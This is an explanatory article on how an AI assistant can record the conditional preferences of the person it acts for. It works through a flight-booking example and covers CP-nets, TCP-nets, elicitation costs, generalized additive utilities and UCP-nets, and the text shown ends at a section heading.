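# How an AI assistant should represent the conditional preferences of the person it acts for

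## What the assistant must know about its principal

An AI assistant that books, buys or negotiates for someone makes choices that the person does not approve one by one. It needs a record of what the person wants, such as a table of rules, a scoring formula, a file of past purchases or a paragraph of instructions. Many preferences depend on circumstances (a flight that suits a holiday may be wrong for a meeting), so the record must also include the conditions under which each preference holds.

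A purchase can be bad even if every statement in such a record is true. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys a ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller wanted to avoid but never ruled out, and the ticket may well be nonrefundable. The agent followed the instruction and had no design fault. Ellis and Huang attribute the problem to preferences that the traveller's instruction left out. They expect such gaps to persist because people may be unable to specify their preferences in full.

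The Melbourne flight is a made-up case, but agents fail in much the same way in tests. In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 AI agents on 800 trip-planning tasks, using a synthetic database of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars. Most tasks involved one or more types of traveller, such as elderly people or people with children, and each type needed certain facilities that the request did not mention. The strongest agent, GPT-5.6, met these unstated needs on 46.3% of the tasks where they applied. It scored at least 86.7% on every other dimension, including keeping to the budget and leaving enough time to get from place to place. The unstated needs were also of an easy kind, since a fixed table matched each type of traveller to the facilities, and no such table exists for one person's tastes.

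Travel is also a task that people want to delegate. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults with some experience of AI how much of various tasks they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Travel had the highest average of nine areas of life, at 2.40, and in 21.1% of the travel answers people chose 4. But in November 2026 United Airlines banned AI agents from booking its flights, citing security risks and possible conflict with federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026).

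### Ana's flights

An assistant's *principal* is the person it acts for. The term comes from the economics of delegation. Anthropic uses it more broadly in its constitution for its Claude models, where the principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and the end users. The narrow sense is enough for booking a flight, where the principal is the one person whose trip it is.

An assistant books flights for its principal, Ana. The flights differ on three features, or *attributes*: direct or one-stop, day or overnight, and aisle or window seat. An option is a choice of one value for each attribute, such as a direct overnight flight with a window seat. Ana travels either for work or with her family. Her preferences depend on the *context*, the circumstances that the assistant must take as given. The purpose of the trip is part of the context rather than an attribute, because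 the assistant does not choose it.

Her preferences are these:

- She prefers a direct flight to a one-stop flight.
- On work trips she prefers to fly by day, on family trips overnight.
- On a day flight she prefers the aisle, on an overnight flight the window.

Only Ana's preference for direct flights holds in all circumstances. Her others are *conditional preferences*, meaning that each holds only when something else has a given value. Her preferred flight time depends on the context, so the assistant has to find out whether the trip is for work and then treat the answer as settled. Her preferred seat depends on another attribute, which the assistant itself picks. If only overnight flights are left, her preferred seat changes, and an assistant that had recorded "aisle" as her seat would choose the wrong one.

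Ana could also put all this in a short note:

> I prefer direct flights. For work I want to fly by day, because I can't sleep in a seat. With my family I want to fly overnight. I like an aisle seat by day and a window seat overnight.

The note contains everything in the list, plus one reason. That reason does not change how any two of the flights described so far compare, but it could matter a good deal if an airline offers Ana something other than a seat.

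### All else equal

The statement "Ana prefers a direct flight to a one-stop flight" leaves out its conditions, since she almost certainly doesn't want a direct flight at any price and any hour. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives a similar example in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences* (2009). While shopping for a living-room table with his wife, he remarked that a round one would be better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square one that is otherwise much the same in height, wood, finish and price, not that every round table is better than every square one. This is the *all else equal* reading of a preference, which philosophers often call *ceteris paribus*, and Hansson thought that most of the preferences people express are of this type.

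Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, give the idea an exact form. Take a set of attributes X and let Y be all the others. Write x₁ and x₂ for two ways of filling in X, y₁ and y₂ for two ways of filling in Y, and ⪰ for "is at least as good as". Then X is *preferentially independent* of Y when, for every such choice,

x₁y₁ ⪰ x₂y₁ if and only if x₁y₂ ⪰ x₂y₂.

In words, the order of the X-values stays the same whatever the rest of the option looks like, provided that the rest is the same on both sides of the comparison. Ana's preference for direct flights passes this test. Her preference for the aisle does not, because it turns round when the flight is overnight. It passes a weaker one, conditional independence, in which a third set of attributes Z stays fixed at some value z:

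x₁y₁z ⪰ x₂y₁z if and only if x₁y₂z ⪰ x₂y₂z.

With Z as the time of the flight and z as "day", Ana prefers the aisle whether the flight is direct or not.

The formal version is stricter than Hansson's. He allows the two tables to differ a little, while Boutilier and colleagues hold the remaining attributes exactly fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* discusses several other readings. The strict reading is easy to reason with, but two real flights hardly ever match in everything except the number of stops. The strict reading is therefore usable only if somebody has first decided which differences count as attributes and how finely to divide them.

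It also leaves many comparisons undecided, as Boutilier and colleagues point out. Suppose that someone prefers a₁ to a₂ and, independently, b₁ to b₂. The best combination is then a₁b₁ and the worst is a₂b₂. If a₁b₁ is not available, the two statements give no way to choose between a₁b₂ and a₂b₁, because each is better in one respect and worse in the other. Ana has this problem on any work trip with no direct day flight, when the choice is between a direct overnight flight and a day flight with one stop. She has told her assistant that she likes direct flights and, for work, day flights, but not which she would give up.

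In the Melbourne case, the agent took "cheapest" to mean that any lower fare beats any higher one, whatever comes with it. With "all else equal" added, the instruction would only have meant taking the cheaper of two otherwise similar itineraries. That reading would not have been enough to find the traveller a good flight either, but the agent could have seen that the instruction did not settle the choice between a low fare with a long wait and a higher fare without one. It could then have asked before paying.

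### Why a complete list fails

Ana could instead rank every option from best to worst, which would leave the assistant with nothing to interpret and no trade-offs to resolve.

Three attributes with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 options, which Ana could rank in 8! = 40,320 different orders if she has no ties. Suppose the assistant asks only which of two options she prefers. Each question has two possible answers, so fifteen questions can distinguish at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 orders, and ranking all eight options can therefore take sixteen. Ana's order differs between the two contexts in which she flies, so learning both orders could take up to thirty-two questions.

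Few people would sit through that to book a flight. Ten two-valued attributes give 1,024 options, and by the same reasoning a full ranking can take more than 8,700 comparisons in each context. Real attributes such as price and departure time have far more than two values. The number of options is the product of the number of values each attribute can take, so it grows exponentially with the number of attributes, which is why Boutilier and colleagues call direct assessment usually infeasible.

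An assistant can find the best of eight flights with seven comparisons, so it doesn't need Ana's whole ranking to make one booking. But if her favourite is sold out, or doesn't exist on the next route, the assistant has to ask her more questions. Asking Ana to compare options before every booking would save her little effort.

Her preferences can be recorded more briefly than in a full ranking because they have structure. The three lines of her list contain five statements, which cover both contexts. Doyle and Wellman (1994) argued in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* that expressing general patterns of preference requires a language for whole classes of outcomes. "Direct rather than one-stop" is a statement of that kind, since it orders four pairs of options in each context. The list leaves open the trade-off between a direct overnight flight and a one-stop day flight,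 which a full ranking would have settled. Shorter records are possible because they assume something about how the preferences are related or leave something out, and usually they do both.

### Four kinds of record and four tests

The assistant can keep four main kinds of record of Ana's preferences. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a graph in which each attribute has a table showing which value Ana prefers, given the values of the attributes that this preference depends on. A utility function gives every option a number, higher for options she likes more, so the assistant can rank any flight against any other. Recorded choices are what Ana booked or picked before, from which the assistant infers what she would pick now. Free-text instructions are her note as she wrote it, which a language model interprets when there is a flight to book. (Ellis and Huang invented the Melbourne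 traveller to introduce an experiment that compares recorded choices with written instructions.) These kinds can be combined, for example by having a language model turn the note into a CP-net. Whatever its form, this record is the assistant's *representation* of Ana's preferences.

No representation is best at everything, and four tests bring out the differences.

When the record of a principal's preferences does not settle a choice, the assistant might notice the gap, or it might guess and make a booking. Such gaps are normal, and carelessness is not the only cause. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* that people often find out which trade-offs they would accept only when they see actual options. Someone who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 may be happy with a 3.3 if the meal is cheap enough, but cannot say beforehand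 how cheap it would have to be.

To measure the effect of such omissions, Zhang and colleagues built 88 travel tasks around simulated users with hidden preferences. Less than 1% of the plans a user would have accepted satisfied the user's opening request (with plans weighted more heavily the further they were from the borderline). Adding one well-chosen trade-off to the request raised this to about 54%, and the share of tasks in which the same planner delivered an acceptable plan rose from 12% to 55%. Because the users were simulated and the tasks were chosen to contain such a trade-off, these figures do not show how often ordinary requests go wrong. Still, when 20 people judged a sample of the cases, the majority agreed with the simulated user in 11 of 12 scenarios and the vote was tied in the other.

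The assistant needs a record that can hold preferences that change with circumstances, and it must be able to tell which circumstances it is in. Ana's past bookings may well include both day and overnight flights, and if nobody noted which trips were for work, the mix looks like indecision. *iPrefBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that operate a user's phone, includes tasks in which a current instruction overrides an old habit, or in which recent behaviour suggests that the user's preferences are changing.

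*Questions needed.* An assistant can ask Ana too few questions to make the record good enough to use, or more than it needs. According to *iPrefBench*, an agent that silently makes unsupported assumptions can drift away from what the user meant, while one that asks for what it could have inferred from the user's history defeats the purpose of having an agent. Zhang and colleagues limit feedback in their tasks to ten units, one for each question answered or plan judged. None of the agents they tested on travel ended with a request that let through more than 32% of the acceptable plans.

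*Novel choices.* When the assistant faces a kind of choice that was not considered when the record was made, the natural measure of its performance is *regret*, which is how much worse its choice is for Ana than the best available option. A mild form of novelty is a new combination of familiar attributes. Zhang and colleagues test for this by scoring a revised request on every possible plan, including those the user never saw. The harder form is a new attribute, such as the length of the layover in the Melbourne case, where the agent's instructions mentioned only price and route. For Ana, it might be a bed that folds flat on an overnight flight for a work trip. Her list ranks that flight below the day flight, like any other overnight flight, but her note gives a reason to doubt this ranking, because she said she can't sleep in a seat.

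## Conditional preference networks

A CP-net holds only statements like those in Ana's list. Boutilier and colleagues designed it for people who lack the patience, or sometimes the ability, to rank every option or put numbers on them. A few such statements are enough to imply an order over all the options, but the order leaves some pairs unranked and includes some rankings that the person never stated.

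### Parents, tables and improving flips

For each attribute in the network, a person names the other attributes that can change her preference over its values. These are the attribute's *parents*. For every combination of the parents' values, she ranks the attribute's values, all else equal. The graph has an arrow from each parent to the attribute, and her rankings make up the attribute's *conditional preference table*.

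In symbols, let X be an attribute, U its parents and Y all the remaining attributes. The network assumes that X is conditionally preferentially independent of Y given U. A row of X's table puts a value x above a value x′ when the parents have the values u. A ranking of the options *satisfies* the network if, for every such row and every way y of filling in the rest,

u x y ≻ u x′ y,

where ≻ means "is better than". Usually many different rankings satisfy the same network. One option counts as preferred to another only if all of those rankings agree on it.

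An assistant can compare two options without listing the rankings. An *improving flip* changes one attribute to a better value, according to the row that applies, and leaves the others unchanged. Boutilier and colleagues proved that in a network without cycles, one option is preferred to another exactly when a series of improving flips leads from the worse to the better. If no series leads from either option to the other, the two are *incomparable*. This doesn't mean that the person likes them equally, since she may well have a strong preference that the network lacks.

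### Ana's network

Ana's five statements become five rows:

| Attribute | Depends on | When | Preferred order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | nothing | always | direct ≻ one-stop |
| Time | purpose of the trip | work | day ≻ overnight |
| Time | purpose of the trip | family | overnight ≻ day |
| Seat | time | day flight | aisle ≻ window |
| Seat | time | overnight flight | window ≻ aisle |

The purpose of the trip is a parent but, being part of the context, it has no table of its own. It might seem harmless to record Ana as indifferent between work trips and family trips, but then the network would contradict itself. Boutilier and colleagues show the problem with a two-attribute example, which for Ana comes out like this (~ means "equally good"):

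work, day ≻ work, overnight ~ family, overnight ≻ family, day ~ work, day.

A work trip by day would be better than itself. So the purpose has to stay unranked.

On a work trip four of the five rows apply. Leaving stops aside for the moment, they put the combinations of time and seat in a single chain:

day, aisle ≻ day, window ≻ overnight, window ≻ overnight, aisle.

Each step changes one attribute. The first and last steps use the seat rows and the middle one uses the time row. (On a family trip the chain is overnight-window, overnight-aisle, day-aisle, day-window.)

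The middle step compares a day flight with a window seat, which is the wrong seat for a day flight, to an overnight flight with a window seat, which is the right seat at the wrong time. The network ranks the day flight higher, although Ana never said that the time matters more to her than the seat. The ranking follows from the words "all else equal", because if she prefers day flights on work trips whatever the seat, she prefers them when both flights offer only a window. In general, violating the preference for a parent variable is worse than violating the preference for its child, which Boutilier and colleagues call somewhat surprising.

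The priority of parent variables has a limit, which the paper illustrates with a dinner. The diner prefers meat to fish as a main course. With meat she prefers fish soup, and with fish she prefers vegetable soup. She prefers white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. This network ranks 27 of the 28 pairs of dinners. In the remaining pair, one dinner has the wrong main course but the right soup and wine to go with it (fish, vegetable soup, red wine). The other has the right main course but the wrong soup for that course and the wrong wine for that soup (meat, vegetable soup, white wine). The network therefore does not determine whether violating the preference for the main course is worse than violating the preferences for both soup and wine.

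If Ana thinks the middle step is wrong, because she minds a bad seat more than a bad hour, then her preferred time depends on the seat as well as the seat on the time, and the arrows form a cycle. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, give a simple example. A diner wants red wine with meat and meat with red wine, but white wine with fish and fish with white wine. These preferences are consistent, but no network without cycles can express them. They conclude that networks without cycles are too weak even for some simple matters. In the experience of Boutilier and colleagues, however, natural examples with cycles are hard to find, because a cycle implies that all the attributes in it are equally important, and one can often merge the attributes instead. Ana's assistant could treat time and seat as a single attribute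 with four values. She would then have to order the four combinations herself, which is easy with two attributes but quickly becomes tedious with more.

With stops included, the eight flights make 28 pairs. The four direct flights form a chain, which accounts for six ranked pairs, and the four one-stop flights account for another six. That leaves 16 pairs with one flight of each kind. In ten of them, the direct flight has an equal or better combination of time and seat, so it is preferred. In the other six, it has the worse combination, and the flights are incomparable. The network therefore ranks 22 of the 28 pairs.

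One of the six pairs is a one-stop day flight with an aisle seat and a direct overnight flight with a window seat. The first has only one improving flip, from one-stop to direct, which gives the best flight. The second can reach the same flight by flipping from overnight to day and then from window to aisle. Neither path passes through the other option.

Another of the six pairs is a direct day flight with a window seat and a one-stop day flight with an aisle seat. Hardly anyone would change planes to get an aisle seat, but Ana's five rows don't rule out that preference. Of the 40,320 possible rankings of eight flights, 14 are consistent with her rows, and in some of those the one-stop flight ranks higher.

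A network leaves the most pairs of options unranked when no attribute depends on another. With ten independent two-valued attributes, it ranks a pair only if one option is at least as good as the other on every attribute, which is true of 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs, or about 11%. Arrows reduce the number of unranked pairs because each arrow also gives the parent attribute priority over the child. The dinner network ranks almost every pair for that reason, though the diner may not have intended all of those rankings.

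### Finding the best flight and comparing two

To find the best option, the assistant goes through the network from parents to children and gives each attribute its best value, given the values already set. Boutilier and colleagues call this a forward sweep. For a work trip, the assistant sets the stops to direct and the time to day, then sets the seat to aisle because the flight is during the day. If only overnight flights are left, it sets the time to overnight first and sweeps through the other attributes, which gives a direct flight with a window seat. The number of steps equals the number of attributes, and in a network without cycles the answer is unique.

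But the sweep assumes that the remaining attributes combine freely. An airline may well sell a direct flight only overnight and a one-stop flight only by day. The assistant then has to compare the listed flights with each other by searching for a series of improving flips from one to another, and it can choose a flip that doesn't lead to the flight it is trying to reach.

In an evening dress example from Boutilier and colleagues, someone prefers black to white for both jacket and trousers. He prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match, and a white one otherwise. To show that a black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt is better than a white jacket with white trousers and a red shirt, a search looks for a series of improving flips from the second outfit to the first. The search can fail if it changes the trousers to black, because no improving flip changes them back to white.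 If it changes the jacket to black first, the jacket and trousers no longer match, so the white shirt becomes preferable, and changing the shirt completes the series in two flips.

How hard the search can get depends on the shape of the graph. Even in a simple chain of attributes, the shortest series of flips can grow with the square of their number, because attributes have to change back and forth. Bigot, Fargier and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks*, avoid writing the series out by working out how often each attribute must change. For networks with cycles, Goldsmith and colleagues proved that comparison is as hard as a standard form of automated planning, in which actions play the part of flips and a plan is a series of them. With two-valued attributes the results are these:

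| Shape of the network | Difficulty of comparing two options | Shown by |
|---|---|---|
| At most one parent per attribute | Linear in the number of attributes | Bigot and colleagues |
| Several parents (up to a fixed limit), no loops even if one ignores the arrows' directions | Polynomial | Boutilier and colleagues |
| At most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete | Boutilier and colleagues |
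| Cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete | Goldsmith and colleagues |

A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard and probably harder. When a network has cycles, even checking that no option comes out better than itself is PSPACE-complete.

This difficulty should not affect Ana's assistant, because ten two-valued attributes give 5,120 possible flips, which a computer can search almost instantly. The difficulty matters for something like a configurable machine with dozens of interdependent parts. For flights, the incomparable pairs are a much bigger problem than the running time.

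If the assistant only needs a sorted list, it can avoid the hard search. For any two options, it looks at the highest attributes in the graph on which they differ, and puts one option first if it is better on all of those. Boutilier and colleagues show that, in a network without cycles, this method can sort m options over n attributes in time proportional to n·m² without contradicting the network. The network never ranks the flight at the top of such a list below another flight on it. But the list also puts incomparable flights in some order, and a reader cannot tell which positions are based on Ana's statements and which are arbitrary.

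Numerical penalties have the same drawback. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues, 2009) translates a network without cycles into weighted constraints, which preserve every preference in the network and allow two options to be compared in linear time. For Ana on a work trip, a penalty of 2 for flying overnight and 1 for the wrong seat reproduces the chain, and any positive penalty for a stop preserves all 22 ranked pairs. But a stop penalty of 4 decides the six open pairs in favour of the direct flight, while a penalty of ½ decides all six the other way. Nothing Ana has said supports either number, and asking her for one would mean starting to elicit a utility function.

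### Stating what matters more

People often say which of two things they care about more, and a CP-net has no place for such a statement. Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2011), in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, add one. Their TCP-nets (the T is for trade-offs) have a second kind of arrow, meaning that one attribute is more important than another. Let X and Y be two attributes whose preferences do not depend on each other, and let w be any way of filling in the rest. Then X is more important than Y if

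x y w ≻ x′ y′ w

whenever x is better than x′ given w, whatever the values y and y′ are.

A single statement of this sort can rank many pairs. If Ana adds that stops matter more to her than the time, she prefers a direct overnight flight to a one-stop day flight with the same seat. When both seats are aisle seats, these are her worst direct flight and her best one-stop flight. She therefore prefers every direct flight to every one-stop flight, and all 28 pairs now have a ranking.

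The opposite statement, that the time matters more than the stops, settles only four of the six open pairs. The flights in the other two pairs have the same time and differ in stops and seat. A second statement, that the stops matter more than the seat, would settle those.

Importance can also be conditional. In an example from Brafman and colleagues, a traveller cares more about the length of the journey than about the airline if she has to give a talk the next day, and more about the airline if she doesn't. They record which attribute matters more in each case in a table attached to the link between the two. They leave out statements that weigh three or more attributes against each other, because they doubt that people naturally express themselves that way.

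However, under this definition, if journey length is more important than airline, saving one minute justifies choosing the worst airline on the list. This is hardly noticeable when each attribute has only two values, but it can produce absurd bookings when attributes are finely divided.

Other extensions change the "all else equal" condition. *Logical conditional preference theories* (Cornelio, Loreggia and Saraswat, 2015) brings several of them into one framework. A CP-theory allows statements such as "I prefer fish to meat, no matter what the dessert is". For Ana, "direct rather than one-stop, no matter what the time and seat are" ranks all 16 mixed pairs at once. Comparative preference theories allow a statement to cover several attributes, for example that someone would rather fly now than drive later, all else equal. Ana could state her trade-off explicitly by saying that she prefers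 a direct overnight flight to a one-stop day flight.

Cornelio and colleagues go further by proposing logical theories, in which the user writes rules in Datalog, a simple logic programming language, to derive which options are better than others. The rules can refer to another person's preferences. In their example, if John prefers Oxford to Manchester, then Mary prefers Manchester. An assistant planning a family trip might need rules like this.

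The rules can also exclude options outright, but a chain of preferences may then run only through permitted options. Suppose window seats on day flights are sold out, and the assistant enters this as an exclusion. The chain for Ana's work trip loses its second link, so the day flight with an aisle seat no longer counts as better than the overnight flight with a window seat. The availability of a third option should not affect that comparison. An assistant using such rules would do better to rank the flights first and then remove the unavailable ones.

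### How many questions it takes

Ana wrote her preferences down, so the assistant can fill in her network by reading them correctly. If a principal has written nothing down, the assistant has to ask to learn both the arrows and the rows.

The cost depends on what it may ask. Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm uses two kinds of question. One asks which of two options the person prefers, where the options differ in a single attribute. The other presents a complete network and asks whether it is right, and if it isn't, the person must supply a pair of options that it gets wrong. According to Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, the algorithm needs at most

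s + e·log₂ n + e + 1

questions, for a network with n attributes, s rows and e arrows. Counting the purpose of the trip, Ana's network has n = 4, s = 5 and e = 2, which gives 5 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 12. Learning her full ranking in both contexts could take up to thirty-two.

Alanazi and colleagues doubt that ordinary users could check a whole network. Their doubt seems justified, since few people would spot the row that misrepresents them in a graph with five tables. The researchers' own algorithm requires users only to make comparisons. Its simplest form assumes that each attribute has two values and at most one parent.

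To learn Ana's seat preference, the assistant asks whether she would like an aisle or a window seat in two situations that differ in everything else. She chooses the aisle for a direct day flight for work and the window for a one-stop overnight flight with her family. Her answers differ, so the seat must have a parent, which could be the purpose, the stops or the time. The assistant then returns to the first situation and changes only the time, asking about a direct overnight flight for work. She chooses the window, so the parent is the time, and both rows of the table are complete. If the assistant had tried another attribute first, it might have needed one more question. When the assistant asks about stops, Ana gives the same answer in both situations, so the stops have no parent.

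For n attributes and e arrows, the method takes at most about 2n + e·log₂ n questions. Ana's network needs two questions for each of three attributes and up to two more for each of two arrows, so ten at most. The assistant skips the questions about which purpose she prefers. No method that asks only for such comparisons can guarantee fewer than 2n questions on networks of this type. With ten attributes and nine arrows, the formula gives about 50 questions, while a full ranking could take more than 8,700. Fifty questions is still a lot for someone booking a flight, but the answers remain useful for later trips.

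The saving comes from the assumption about parents. If the assistant asked about the evening dress, it would find that the person wants a red shirt with a black jacket and black trousers, and also with a white jacket and white trousers. It would wrongly conclude that the choice of shirt depends on nothing. To allow for two parents, its test situations must include every combination of values for each pair of other attributes. With three other attributes, this takes four situations instead of two, and the maximum number of questions for Ana rises from ten to sixteen.

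The tables themselves grow too. With n attributes of m values each and at most k parents per attribute, the network can have as many as

(n − k)·mᵏ + (mᵏ − 1)/(m − 1)

rows. Ten two-valued attributes need at most 19 rows with one parent each, 63 with up to three, and 1,023 with no limit. Without a limit, Alanazi and colleagues show, the assistant may in the worst case have to ask every possible comparison between options that differ in one attribute, of which there are 5,120. A CP-net is therefore a short record only for someone whose preferences depend on few things at a time.

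One advantage of Koriche and Zanuttini's method is that the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of attributes when the person cares about only a few of them. An assistant that can only ask for comparisons has to ask about every attribute at least once, including those the person doesn't care about, such as the meal or the type of aircraft.

All these counts assume that the person answers every question correctly. Alanazi and colleagues also consider people who leave some questions unanswered or get some wrong, and who would respond the same way if asked again. No method is then guaranteed to succeed if the missing or wrong answers affect certain comparisons. Ana's row about seats on overnight flights depends on just four comparisons (work or family, direct or one-stop), so the assistant cannot learn that row if she answers none of them. In a network with no limit on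 parents, a single missing or wrong answer can rule out that guarantee.

If the missing or wrong answers are well spread out, the assistant can work around them. It takes each doubtful question, changes one background attribute at a time, asks all the resulting variants and accepts the majority answer. With ten attributes and at most one parent each, every question has nine variants. The method still finds the exact network if no more than six of the nine go unanswered, or if no more than two get a wrong answer. Wrong answers require more questions overall, because the assistant cannot recognise them and has to check every answer. This raises the total from about 50 questions to about 450, which is more than anyone would put up with.

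It may be more sensible to accept some uncertainty and attach a probability to each row, as Bigot and colleagues do for preferences that are poorly known or that hold only most of the time. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that Ana prefers direct flights, 90% sure about day flights for work and 80% sure about the aisle seat by day. There is then a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 68%, that her favourite for work is a direct day flight with an aisle seat. Multiplying assumes that the rows are independent, which Bigot and colleagues acknowledge may look crude when the probabilities summarise many different customers.

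The question counts are also proved only for people whose preferences form a CP-net. They don't measure the *match rate*, the share of choices in which an assistant picks what its principal would have picked. Boutilier and colleagues argue that networks without cycles are natural based on their work building software that arranges web pages and medical records. The preferences in that software belong to whoever designs the document, such as a physician deciding whether an X-ray should appear next to a scan. Such a designer can think about the tables at leisure and correct them when the page looks wrong, but a traveller with a nonrefundable ticket can't.

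Language models may reduce the number of questions needed. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, tested this in simulated auctions, where bidders have to communicate what they would pay for different bundles of goods. A language model acted as a proxy between the bidder and the auction, and asked the bidder questions in ordinary language. The best design came close to an efficient allocation with a fifth of the questions that a classical learning method needed. The same saving may not carry over to CP-nets, because an auction can reach a good allocation without exact information about every bidder's preferences, whereas the CP-net algorithms recover every row. But the comparison suggests that many of the questions counted in the formulas above are needed because the algorithms start with no information about what people usually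 want. A language model that reads "I can't sleep in a seat" could guess that the time of the flight matters, and use its questions to check the guess.

### Where the model breaks

A CP-net records which option a person prefers but not how strongly. If Ana's network also includes price, with cheaper flights preferred all else equal, then a direct flight and an otherwise identical one-stop flight are incomparable whether the one-stop flight costs $5 less or $500 less. She would presumably find both choices easy. A TCP-net can rank the two flights, but only by making the stop outweigh any saving or any saving outweigh the stop. If the assistant divides prices into bands, the network ignores price differences within a band, and the same problem remains for flights in different bands.

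The tables also leave out risk, which Boutilier and colleagues explicitly set aside by assuming that each choice leads to one known outcome. A one-stop itinerary with a tight connection could get Ana to her destination on time or leave her at an airport overnight. The tables can rank these two outcomes, but they can't be used to determine how large a chance of the second Ana would accept for a better seat or a lower fare.

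The attributes and their values are fixed when someone draws the graph. Two flights with the same stops, time and seat are the same option in Ana's network, even if one has a nine-hour layover.

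## Utility functions and the questions that fix their numbers

A utility function gives every option a number, so it can show that Ana would change planes to save $500 but not to save $5. If the numbers are in dollars, the assistant can add up what a flight's features are worth to her, subtract the fare and compare any two flights.

Numbers also allow choices under risk, because the assistant can weight the utility of each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose that a one-stop day flight is worth $80 to Ana if she makes her connection, and minus $120 if she misses it and spends the night at an airport. A direct overnight flight at the same fare is worth $60. If the chance of missing the connection is p, the one-stop flight is worth 80 − 200p on average, so it is the better choice only when p is below 10%. (The calculation treats dollars as utilities, which is reasonable only if Ana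 has no special aversion to risk over sums of this size.)

When every outcome is certain, a complete ranking is enough to find the best flight. But assistants rarely have a complete ranking, and in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) argue that numbers are useful even without risk. An assistant that knows only that another flight may be better, and not how much better, can't tell whether another question is worth asking.

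### One score per value

The simplest utility function is additive. Each attribute makes its own contribution, whatever the rest of the option looks like:

u(x) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here vᵢ scores the values of attribute i from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and the weight λᵢ is the utility gained by going from worst to best. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) say in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* that most practical applications use this form because a person can think about one attribute at a time. Boutilier and colleagues mention in the paper on CP-nets that in some engineering design problems it is common to assume an additive function and ask users only for the weights.

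The formula can't represent Ana's seat preference because it gives the aisle and the window only one score each, and the aisle must score higher than the window by day but lower overnight. If the assistant estimated the scores from an even mix of day and overnight bookings, the two preferences would roughly cancel out, and Ana would appear not to care where she sits.

Gambles show the same fault. Suppose one coin toss gives Ana either a day flight with an aisle seat or an overnight flight with a window seat, and another gives her either a day flight with a window seat or an overnight flight with an aisle seat. Any additive function rates the two tosses equally, because both offer an even chance of each time and each seat, even though one always gives her the seat she wants for that flight and the other never does.

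### Overlapping groups of attributes

*Generalized additive independence* (GAI), which Peter Fishburn introduced in the 1960s, repairs this by scoring small groups of attributes together. The groups may overlap, and the utility of an option is the sum of its group scores. Ana needs three groups:

u = f₁(stops) + f₂(purpose, time) + f₃(time, seat)

The time appears twice, because its value depends on the purpose of the trip and the value of a seat depends on it. One way to fill in the scores, in dollars, is this:

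| Group | When | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | always | direct 50, one-stop 0 |
| Purpose and time | work | day 70, overnight 0 |
| Purpose and time | family | overnight 30, day 0 |
| Time and seat | day flight | aisle 10, window 0 |
| Time and seat | overnight flight | window 10, aisle 0 |

Ignoring fares, a direct day flight with an aisle seat is worth 50 + 70 + 10 = $130 on a work trip. A one-stop day flight with an aisle seat is worth $80, and a direct overnight flight with a window seat is worth $60. The table ranks all 28 pairs of flights, including the six that Ana's CP-net left open. In four of those six, the one-stop flight ranks higher because it leaves by day and the direct one doesn't, and a day flight adds $70 while a direct flight adds $50. In the other two, the flights leave at the same time of day but differ in stops and seat, and the direct flight is worth $40 more.

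However, the scores in overlapping groups have no meaning on their own. Suppose someone adds 20 to the scores for "work, day" and "family, day", and takes 20 off both seat scores for day flights. Every flight keeps the same total. But an aisle seat by day now scores −10 and an aisle seat overnight still scores 0, so anyone reading the seat table alone would think an aisle seat was worse by day than overnight. In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012), Braziunas and Boutilier describe this as utility flowing from one group to another through the attribute they share. The assistant therefore can't ask Ana for the score in a single cell of the table, but it can ask about differences between scores if she holds the attributes that link the groups at fixed values.

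### UCP-nets

A UCP-net arranges the groups along the arrows of a CP-net. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2013), in *UCP-Networks*, give each attribute X one table, fₓ, which covers X and its parents U, and define

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f₁(x₁, u₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ, uₙ),

with the further requirement that the arrows form a valid CP-net for the resulting ranking. Ana's table has this form, since the time has the purpose as its parent and the seat has the time.

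To meet the requirement, each attribute must outweigh its children, meaning that the gain from improving a parent must be at least as large as any total loss in the values of its children. If Ana has a window seat on a work trip, moving her from an overnight flight to a day flight gains $70 for the time and loses $10 for the seat, so the condition holds. On a family trip, the corresponding figures are $30 and $10.

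If a good seat were worth $30 to her and a day flight only $20, the condition would fail, and with a window seat she would rather fly overnight. The GAI formula can still represent that preference, since it can represent any utility function if the groups are large enough, but UCP-nets can't represent every utility function. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, two matching combinations have utilities of 9 and 8 and the two mismatches have 1 and 2, much like pairing red wine with meat and white wine with fish. Neither attribute can be the parent of the other, so the designer has to merge them into one or extend the definition to allow cycles. Even the extended definition would not cover every utility function.

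With this restriction, the assistant can easily find the best combination in a UCP-net, using the same forward sweep as in a CP-net. It can also compare two options by adding up a few numbers, whereas the same comparison in a CP-net may require a long search. Neither advantage matters much for a list of a few hundred flights.

### What each kind of question demands

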